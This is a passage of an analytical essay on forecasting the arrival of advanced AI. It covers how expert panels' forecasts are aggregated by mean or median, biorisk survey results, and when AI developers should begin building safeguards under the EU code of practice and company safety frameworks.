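Several readers of Ord's essay accepted the broad distribution but drew a different conclusion from it. One argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates because their work would make more difference there, since fewer people are working on the problem now, it is easier to design policies for a world that resembles today's, and an early arrival is more dangerous. The same reader thought that work aimed at early dates would usually remain useful if AI came later, while work aimed at late dates would be less useful if AI came early.

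This argument concerns the payoffs, and it still requires the whole distribution. Suppose a year of work can go towards arrival in the current term, which had a 28% chance in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, or towards arrival later, which had a 72% chance. Let k be how many times more good the work does if it targets the early case and AI does arrive early. If neither kind of work helps in the other case, the early work is better when

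0.28 × k > 0.72,

or when k is above about 2.6. If the early work also keeps half its value when AI arrives late, the condition becomes 0.28 × k + 0.36 > 0.72, and k only has to exceed about 1.3.

The main disagreement is therefore over the size of k and how well the work transfers. Ord accepts that early work is more valuable because the area is neglected, and that this gain is sometimes larger than what a late project loses from the risk of arriving too late. But he doubts that plans designed for today's world would transfer well, because by 2035 there could be different leading companies, different AI technology and a very different political climate. Technical research, which may remain useful under any government, seems more likely to transfer than lobbying that depends on who is in office.

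The calculation also applies only to one additional year of work. As more people prepare for an early arrival, the best remaining projects for that case become less valuable, so a large community should usually divide its effort even if k is high. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to progress very quickly, arrives at a similar test for individual plans, which is that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027 or if it fails when they do.

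Another reader objected that people don't understand distributions and asked what to tell friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. Either summary would have prevented most of the newspapers' errors, although a government would still need the probability of arrival before its own deadline.

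### The case for a single date

A scenario has to place each event in a single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to depict one possible future in detail because claims about AI are often too vague to check. Writing out the whole story also made them notice questions they had missed. Dating each event lets readers say where they disagree and lets everyone see later who was right.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.75 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years, which gives a new forecast of mid-2029.

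A distribution for one date is much harder to test than a scenario. If TED-AI arrives in 2035, that won't refute Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which gave substantial probability to dates after 2032. A scenario's many smaller predictions provide evidence years earlier.

However, a detailed story is much less likely to come true than any one of its steps. If six steps each independently have an 80% chance of happening on schedule, the chance that all six do is only 26%. Delays are also usually larger than time savings, so a story that follows the expected schedule at every step tends to finish early. Lifland made a related point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, when he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the AI has in the story. Any specific goals would have been unlikely.

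A named year can also damage a forecaster's reputation. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without a transformation, even though the authors did not think this unlikely when they published. A scenario could keep its dates and reduce this risk by stating the chance of arrival by the title year as prominently as the year. The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 appears only in the text.

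## Expert panels on AI and biological risk: combining many forecasts

A government preparing for advanced AI is unlikely to rely on one forecaster, since even colleagues such as Kokotajlo and Lifland can make forecasts that differ by years. If it asks a panel, someone has to reduce each expert's distribution to one number, such as her median or her probability of an event, and then combine the experts' numbers into one for the panel. How they do either step can change the government's decision.

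### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios about what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) might be able to do by early 2026.

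The Institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

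The safeguards are measures to stop users from bypassing an AI model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The safeguards lower the median forecast by 0.85 percentage points, which for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. A government weighing that benefit against the cost needs the mean reduction, because the benefit is proportional to the reduction in probability. The mean reduction can be much larger than the reduction in the median. Suppose three experts think the safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, from 1.25% to 0.4% and from 10% to 2%. The median falls by 0.85 points and the mean by about 3.

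The study's chart puts a 95% interval around each median. The interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median, and it can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the spread of forecasts from a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

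Those quartiles are enough to show that the mean was higher than the median. Even if everyone had given the lowest answer that the quartiles allow, the mean would be

(0 + 0.005 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.33%.

The true mean depends mostly on the highest quarter of the answers. If the other answers were spread evenly between the quartiles, a top quarter averaging 2% would give a mean of 0.7%, and one averaging 5% would give a mean of 1.45%. A safeguard that prevents the whole loss and costs 0.5% of that loss would be worth buying at either mean but not at the median.

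### Five forecasters and a 10% threshold

Suppose a regional health service has 1,000 beds for infectious patients and expects an outbreak next winter. Renting an extra ward costs a tenth of the loss from running out of beds, so the service should rent if the chance of needing more than 1,000 beds is above 10%. Five forecasters each give a normal distribution for the peak number of patients, with a standard deviation of 200.

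| Forecaster | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 535 | 791 | 1% |
| B | 589 | 846 | 2% |
| C | 650 | 906 | 4% |
| D | 793 | 1,049 | 15% |
| E | 949 | 1,206 | 40% |
| **Average** | **703** | **960** | **12.4%** |
| **Middle forecaster** | **650** | **906** | **4%** |

The average probability is 12.4%, so the service should rent the ward. The median is only 4%, so a service that used the median would not rent the ward. A service that averaged the 90th percentiles would not rent it either, because that average is 960 patients, which is below 1,000. If the service had asked only for best guesses, all five would have been below 1,000 and the panel would have looked unanimous.

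Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to averaging the five distributions, or to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from her curve, as SaferAI's simulation does. The variance of the combined distribution is

average variance within forecasters + variance between their means,

which is about 200² + 150² here, for a standard deviation of 250. Averaging every percentile instead gives a normal curve centred on 703 with a standard deviation of 200. That curve keeps the forecasters' average uncertainty but leaves out their disagreement, and it gives only a 7% chance of needing more than 1,000 beds.

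Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles both give a mean of 703 patients, and the two means are equal for any set of distributions with finite means. The choice of method therefore doesn't matter if the payoff is linear in the number of patients. It does matter if the payoff is a step, as in this example, or if the decision rule requires a stated level of confidence.

### The Delft dike exercise

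The gap between the two methods is much larger when experts' ranges don't overlap. TU Delft's *More on averaging quantiles* uses a fictional case in which two experts judge the probability that a dike will fail in severe conditions. One thinks failure is unlikely and the other likely. The exercise combines their distributions with equal weights and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, based on how well each expert answered questions with known answers. The rows for averaged percentiles below are weighted averages of the experts' own percentiles.

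| Probability of failure | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Distributions averaged, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 2% | 6% | 86% |
| Percentiles averaged, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 9.3% | 13% | 18% |
| Distributions averaged, equal weights | 2% | 46% | 90% |
| Percentiles averaged, equal weights | 38.5% | 45% | 50% |

The first expert is 95% sure that the probability of failure is below 10%, and the second is 95% sure that it is above 75%. Averaging their percentiles with equal weights gives a narrow range of 38.5% to 50%, which neither expert believes. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gives a range of 2% to 90%, which at least shows the disagreement. The median of this averaged distribution, 46%, is no more meaningful than the narrow range, because it falls in the gap between the experts' estimates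 and depends on how the software spreads the last few per cent of each expert's probability.

With unequal weights, the choice of averaging method could decide whether the dike passes an inspection. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 20%, the dike passes when the experts' percentiles are averaged (95th percentile of 18%) and fails when their distributions are averaged (86%). The second result is right for anyone who accepts the weights, because the weights give Expert 2 a 10% chance of being correct.

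### What a published median leaves out

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts every month, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For uncertain quantities, each expert gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The headline figure is usually the median of the experts' medians. For example, the panel's figure for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 is 18%.

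Murphy and colleagues also averaged the experts' distributions and found that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within experts and 51% from disagreement between them. A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of the variation, and they warn that the bands in their own charts are not confidence intervals. Experts can disagree widely. A quarter of them thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%.

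The panel switches from medians to averages when experts divide 100% among several scenarios, because medians need not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second gives 20%, 70% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 20% and 70%. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%, while the averages of 33%, 37% and 30% add up to 100%.

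A median date can also leave out the chance that the event doesn't happen within the forecast period. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The 2050 figure excludes the other 20%. A person who held both views would give only a 40% chance by 2050, and her overall median would be around 2057.

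AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting the median expert's probability for two dates, followed by the range of probabilities that the middle half of experts gave for one of those dates. Readers can then see how unsure the typical expert is and how much the experts differ.

### The Delphi study's count of 18 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) based a more prominent claim on averages in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts divided their probability for each of 24 kinds of AI risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or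 more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

If organisations and governments take no new measures, the mean of the experts' probabilities of catastrophic harm is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards, it is at least 10% for five.

Counting medians could give a different number. Suppose four-fifths of the experts give a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the rest give it 40%. The mean is 12%, which meets the 10% threshold, but the median is 5%. Given only the published means, the number of medians at or above 10% could in principle be anything from 0 to 24, because half of a panel can answer zero while the other half answers 10% or much more. Estimates of small probabilities usually have a long upper tail, as in Parry and colleagues' survey, so the number is probably lower than 18. The study's data are public, so anyone who wants to base a policy on the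 count can check the medians first.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move some risks across it. Sampling error could do the same. The mean for the top risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. A risk with a mean of 12% and an interval of similar width could easily belong below 10%.

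Reducing each expert's distribution to its mean can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean severity, 3.49 on the five-point scale, but the chance of catastrophic harm is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. A government that ranked risks by mean severity would treat the two as equal, although dangerous capabilities are about 30% more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

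### The case for the mean

If the health service thinks each of its five forecasters is equally likely to have the right model, it should act on the average of their probabilities, 12.4%. For the same reason, the mean is the right summary when a single expert is unsure about a probability.

The average also gives weight to a minority that may know something the others don't. Forecaster E might have treated patients with the new strain. The median would be 4% whether she answered 40% or 100%, so her knowledge couldn't affect the decision unless A, B or C came to agree with her.

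There is a mathematical argument too. Score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average:

(average p − outcome)² ≤ average of (p − outcome)².

Unlike the mean forecast, the median can score worse than the individuals do on average. If five people give 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% and 50% and the event doesn't happen, the median scores 0.25, while the individuals average 0.15 and the mean forecast scores 0.09.

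The mean and the median both leave out information when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance, and each independently finds evidence that raises her estimate to 10%. The mean and the median are both 10%, but combining the two pieces of evidence gives 55%. Panel members who share their reasons can get closer to 55% than the mean or median of their estimates.

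### The case for the median

One extreme expert can move the mean a long way, as happened in Livermore's earthquake study. On a large panel, some extreme answers will be mistakes. If forecaster E had typed 40% when she meant 4%, correcting the error would lower the mean from 12.4% to 5.2% and reverse the decision, but the median would stay at 4%.

Mistakes distort the mean most when the true probability is small, because an answer can then be far too high but only slightly too low. Suppose 95 experts on a panel of 100 give an epidemic a 0.3% chance and five misread the question and answer 50%. The mean is 2.8%, more than nine times what the careful experts believe. The median is also harder to manipulate. An expert who wants the extra ward could answer 100% and raise the mean to 24.4%.

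However, when a panel splits into two camps, the median can be unstable and mostly reflects whom the organisers invited. A panel on biological risk could split this way. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for human extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. Suppose 26 people on a panel give the first figure and 25 give the second. The median is 0.01%. If one person switches from the first figure to the second, the median becomes 1%, a hundred times higher, while the mean only moves from 0.50% to 0.51%.

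The median can also be higher than the mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the median of four AI models' forecasts and gives a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The lowest of the four forecasts was 1.5% and the highest 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the mean must be about (1.5 + 6 + 6 + 7.5) ÷ 4 = 5.3%. The mean is lower because the lowest forecast is much further from the median than the highest is.

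The choice between the mean and the median depends largely on why the experts' answers differ. The median discards information if experts have different evidence or different models of the world, while the mean adds noise if they share the same evidence and some were careless. Organisers can often find out why answers differ by asking people with extreme answers to explain them, and the standing panel already collects written reasons. For a decision that depends on expected loss, the best approach is to remove answers found to be mistaken and average the rest. When nobody can check the answers, the median is safer against mistakes, but it shouldn't be used as the probability in a cost-loss calculation.

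### How panel forecasts compared with events

Several of the Institute's forecasts can already be compared with what happened:

| Forecast | Panel's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virologists on the troubleshooting test | After 2030 for most participants | April 2025 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) | Parity in July 2026 |
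| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

The most striking miss was on the virology test, where OpenAI's o3 model reached the mark within months of the survey. The experts may still have thought an early date possible, since someone whose median is 2031 might give a pass by early 2026 a 20% chance. The panel's median risk estimates were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. One person who held both estimates consistently could have given the early pass at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This is only a rough check, because medians from different people don't have to be consistent with each other.

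The early pass should also have raised the panel's estimate of epidemic risk to about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3's result and still got a median of 0.3%. The participants and the definition of an outbreak differed, but people may be poor at predicting how an event will change their estimates.

The ForecastBench result is less clear. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates from February 2026. It also notes that the human scores date from 2024 and that many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity means the AI systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans, whereas the panel had forecast when AI would beat them. Even so, AI matched skilled humans well before either group's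 median date for AI to beat them.

The laboratory forecast erred in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic steps in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters had the lowest median forecast for the AI group, 16%, and the virologists had the highest, 40%. The virologists were the most specialised group but were furthest from the result, so an analyst can't assume that high forecasts on a panel reflect inside knowledge.

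The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports probabilities as well as dates for the 2022 tournament, which makes a fairer test. Domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred on three AI benchmarks, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but neither had treated the results as impossible. A plan that prepared for any outcome with at least a 20% probability would have covered all three results if it used the experts' figures. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons.

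### Evidence on which method forecasts better

Good evidence suggests that combining forecasts helps. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) had 562 volunteers forecast outbreaks of 19 diseases over 15 months, and the combined forecasts outperformed every individual forecaster. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports well-calibrated forecasts from a method that turned each expert's lowest, most likely and highest values into a triangular distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights. This result supports averaging distributions, but it doesn't show that medians would have done worse.

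The choice of panel members may matter more than the formula for combining their forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs almost matched the professionals, scoring 0.26 points per question below them, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below.

Selecting people by accuracy changed the epidemic forecasts less. The 15 members of Parry and colleagues' panel who best predicted the laboratory results gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, a small change next to the 200-fold gap between the panel's quartiles. Past accuracy could still help on questions about AI progress, where a person's errors on different questions tend to be correlated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected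 human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so benchmark results give some evidence about whose forecasts of that date are more reliable.

For rare disasters, we cannot learn from the record soon enough whether to use the mean or the median. If the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 94% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 74%. Twenty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note a similar shortage of resolved forecasts about advanced AI. They advise governments to use such forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and to ask how each action would change the probabilities, as Williams and colleagues did for safeguards.

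## AI developers' safety rules: when to start preparing

After choosing which scenarios to prepare for, a developer must still decide when to start. AI developers' safety rules typically call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Some safeguards can take a year or more to build, so a developer that waits until its model reaches the threshold may start too late. To start in time, a developer needs either a forecast of when its model will reach the threshold or a test that gives enough warning.

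### Timelines in the EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework that sorts serious risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do. For each risk, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

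The code's final text of July 2025 lets developers give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and joint forecasts. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. But the code doesn't specify whether a single date should be the mean, the median or the most likely date, or how much probability a range should contain.

The code asks for the time when developers "reasonably foresee" passing the next tier, without attaching a probability to those words. Suppose a developer's forecast is lognormal with a median of 50 months and a σ of 1, and the safeguards for the next tier take 18 months to build. The same forecast could appear in its framework in several ways:

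| What the developer reports | Months from now | Does it suggest there is time to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| The date by which arrival is more likely than not | 50 | Yes |
| The date by which arrival has a one in ten chance | 14 | No |
| A 50% range | 25 to 98 | Yes |
| A 90% range | 10 to 259 | No |

Developers must describe in the framework the safeguards that each tier would require, but they don't have to state how long those safeguards take to build. The regular review of the framework covers how the developer expects to build and use its models over only the next 12 months, and the report on each model covers development plans for only the next six. Developers must also act before proceeding if a risk is likely to become unacceptable "soon", which the code leaves undefined. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, "soon" would have to mean at least 18 months for the safeguard to be ready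 in time.

Outsiders may not see the estimates, because developers give the EU's AI Office their full framework but publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR's (2025) example of a framework that follows the code includes an estimate of when a developer may reach higher tiers. OpenAI's public summary is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The AI Office can now ask questions about these documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later. But judging a forecast takes specialist staff. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the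 AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, lists capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one, but doesn't require a forecast of when a model will reach them. Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The reports must include plans for monitoring and reducing risks.

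Parts of the policy still depend on forecasts. Anthropic will treat the threshold for AI that automates AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be to "expect" this. METR's November estimate of a doubling, caused mostly by AI, comes close to this description. Another clause commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary when it has built or "will imminently develop" such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. This clause requires two forecasts but doesn't specify a probability for either.

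OpenAI acts on the capabilities a model shows in testing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so those safeguards have to be ready earlier, possibly before training ends. These rules come from the April 2025 version. OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach when it published its governance framework in 2026.

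Google DeepMind's framework, listed as version 3.0 in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), defines its cyber threshold by harm. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model crosses the threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Read literally, expected harm is a mean, so the wording specifies how to summarize a distribution over the amount of harm, but not one over the date when a model will cross the threshold. Defining the threshold by harm also makes that date harder to forecast, because harm depends on the number of attackers and the strength of defenses as well as on the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anyone forecasting when "dangerous cyber capability" will arrive therefore has to specify whose threshold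 they mean.

### Starting now or at the next review

Suppose safeguards take a lead time of ℓ months to build and the developer will next review its plans in Δ months. It can start building now or wait for the review. If the whole loss occurs when the capability arrives without safeguards, there are three cases:

- **Arrival before ℓ:** the safeguards are too late either way.
- **Arrival between ℓ and ℓ + Δ:** they are ready in time only if the developer starts now.
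- **Arrival after ℓ + Δ:** they are ready in time either way.

Starting now therefore makes a difference only in the middle case. If T is the arrival date, L the loss and S what the developer saves by waiting, it should start now if

P(ℓ < T ≤ ℓ + Δ) × L > S.

The one-off cost-loss rule compares the whole cost of protection with the loss it prevents. Here the developer may build the safeguards whether or not it starts early, so only the added cost of starting three months earlier matters.

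If the lead time is 18 months and the next review is in 3 months, waiting for the review risks being unprepared should arrival come between 18 and 21 months from now. The lognormal forecast puts the chance of that at about 4%. With a loss of 100 from being unprepared and a saving of 2 from waiting, starting now prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4, twice what waiting would save, so the developer should start now. Waiting would be right only if the chance were below 2%.

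The saving from waiting includes the value of what the developer would learn. Suppose the first three months of work cost 6, and there is a 30% chance that the next review will show that the safeguards are unnecessary. By waiting, the developer avoids an expected 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 of wasted work. If spending the money later is worth another 0.2, the total saving is 2. If the review were unlikely to change the developer's decision, waiting for it would avoid almost no wasted work, and the case for starting now would be much stronger.

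A developer that forgets the lead time would make the opposite decision. It would count only the chance that the capability arrives before the next review, about 0.2%, which gives an expected loss of 0.2. Because this is less than the saving of 2, the developer would wait.

Frequent reviews don't solve the problem, because they split one large risk into many small ones. If the developer postpones at four reviews in a row and saves 2 each time, it saves 8 in total. But the safeguards will be ready after 30 months instead of 18, and the 15% chance of arrival between those dates creates an expected loss of 15. With monthly reviews, each postponement would add a risk of only about 1.3%, which is easy to dismiss.

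### Why a single date cannot settle it

The chance of arrival in the window is the chance of arrival by 21 months minus the chance of arrival by 18 months. A single summary of the distribution doesn't give both. The two forecasts below have the same mean, median, mode and 10th percentile but lead to opposite decisions.

| Months until arrival | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15% | 15% |
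| 16 | 0% | 2% |
| 20 | 4% | 0% |
| 24 | 0% | 2% |
| 50 | 41% | 41% |
| 90 | 40% | 40% |
| **Mean** | **59 months** | **59 months** |
| **Median and mode** | **50 months** | **50 months** |
| **10th percentile** | **12 months** | **12 months** |
| **Chance of arrival between 18 and 21 months** | **4%** | **0%** |
| **Decision** | **Start now** | **Wait** |

A few percentiles differ between the two forecasts, such as the 16th, which is 20 months in forecast A and 16 months in forecast B. But a rule based on the 16th percentile would fail on other forecasts. For example, a forecast could give a 15.5% chance of arrival before 18 months and a 1% chance at 20 months. Its 16th percentile would also be 20 months, which is inside the window, but the developer should wait because the chance of arrival in the window is below 2%.

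A planner might instead subtract the lead time from a forecast date to get a starting date. For both forecasts, the median puts the start 32 months from now and the mean puts it 41 months from now. The 10th percentile puts it six months ago. As in the presidential-term example, none of these dates depends on the costs.

Fixed planning horizons make it harder to decide when to start preparing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. If officials judged the lognormal forecast by its median of 50 months, they would leave the risk out, even though it has a 23% chance of arriving within two years. If a response takes 18 months to prepare, a two-year horizon also leaves at most six months to decide.

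Developers can already report a full distribution under the EU code, which contains everything the calculation needs from a forecast. For most purposes, it would be enough to require the lead time for each major safeguard, the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard could be ready, and the chance that it arrives in the following review period. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises a review of the code at least every two years, when these figures could be added.

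### Arrivals before the safeguards could be ready

The lognormal forecast gives a 15% chance that the capability arrives within 18 months. The expected loss from these early arrivals is 15, nearly four times the loss that starting now would prevent. The 18-month project would finish too late to reduce this loss, so the developer needs something faster.

The developer could pay to speed up the work. Cutting the lead time from 18 months to 12 would protect against the capability arriving between 12 and 18 months from now, which has a 7.7% chance, so it would be worth paying up to 7.7. The developer could also use interim measures. The EU code's examples include giving access only to vetted users, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and withholding the files that would let anyone run it. Suppose such measures take three months to set up and would prevent half the loss until the full safeguards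 are ready. They would help if the capability arrived between 3 and 18 months from now, which has a 15% chance, so they are worth up to 7.5. Adding the two figures would overstate the value of doing both, because the two options cover some of the same early arrivals.

A developer can also stop work on the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy commits Anthropic to delays only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors do, although the company may pause in others. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

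A pause changes the calculation, because its cost grows with every month of waiting. Starting now then helps even if the capability arrives before 18 months, since the safeguards are still ready three months sooner and the pause ends three months earlier. If a pause costs 5 a month, starting now saves

- 15% × 3 months × 5 = 2.3 from arrivals before 18 months, and
- 4% × 1.5 months × 5 = 0.3 from arrivals in the window, where the pause would last half as long on average.

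The total of 2.6 is still more than the saving of 2, so the developer should start now. The same reasoning applies if the developer doesn't pause but harm builds up steadily until the safeguards are ready. A developer facing that kind of loss should consider the whole period up to ℓ + Δ, not only the last three months.

### Acting on test results

A developer can also leave dates out of its rules and act when a model passes a test. Under such rules, often called if-then commitments, the developer must have safeguard Y if a model can do X. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as "tripwires rather than forecasts", because the rule specifies who acts and how, and nobody has to predict when.

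Basing a rule on test results is an advantage when experts disagree as much as they do about AI, because two people whose median dates differ by years can agree on the same test and the same response. An inspector can also check a test result today, whereas a forecast for 2030 may take years to prove wrong. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action.

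The rule works only if the test gives enough warning. A model might pass the trigger level just after one test, and nobody would notice until the next. The trigger therefore has to precede the danger by at least the lead time ℓ plus the interval between tests. With an 18-month lead time and tests every three months, that is 21 months.

Anthropic used to require a fixed "6× buffer" between its current models and a capability threshold. According to the policy's change log, the company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The same update lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their tests.

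How much warning a buffer gives depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the buffer is the sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) needed before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's policy uses ninefold growth a year to illustrate a normal rate of progress, and 81-fold growth to illustrate double that rate. The warning in years is the logarithm of the buffer divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

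| Growth in effective compute | Warning from a 6× buffer | Warning left if a test comes three months late | Buffer needed for 21 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 47× |
| 81× a year | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | About 2,200× |

At either rate, a 6× buffer would be too small for safeguards that take 18 months, but it could be enough for measures that take a month or two. A buffer sized for the slower rate also gives only half as much warning if AI begins to speed up AI research, when a developer may need it most.

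Choosing a trigger therefore still requires a forecast of the time between passing a test and reaching the danger. That gap is usually easier to estimate than a date several years away, because earlier models give some evidence of how quickly one result follows another. But the gap still has a distribution, and the developer should consider the chance that it is short. If there is a 10% chance that the gap is shorter than 21 months, relying on the trigger carries an expected loss of up to 10, even if the median gap is four years.

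Governments have to meet the same condition. Mengesha and colleagues rated whether a state could use particular powers, such as shutting down an AI system, quickly enough in a range of crises. In most cases it couldn't unless it had already prepared. They had rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, so the result is only an illustration. They recommend that governments first prepare responses that would help in many different scenarios, which avoids ranking the scenarios by likelihood. This is a sensible way to choose what to prepare, but a government still needs probabilities to decide whether preparation is worth its cost this year.

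### The cyber results of 2026

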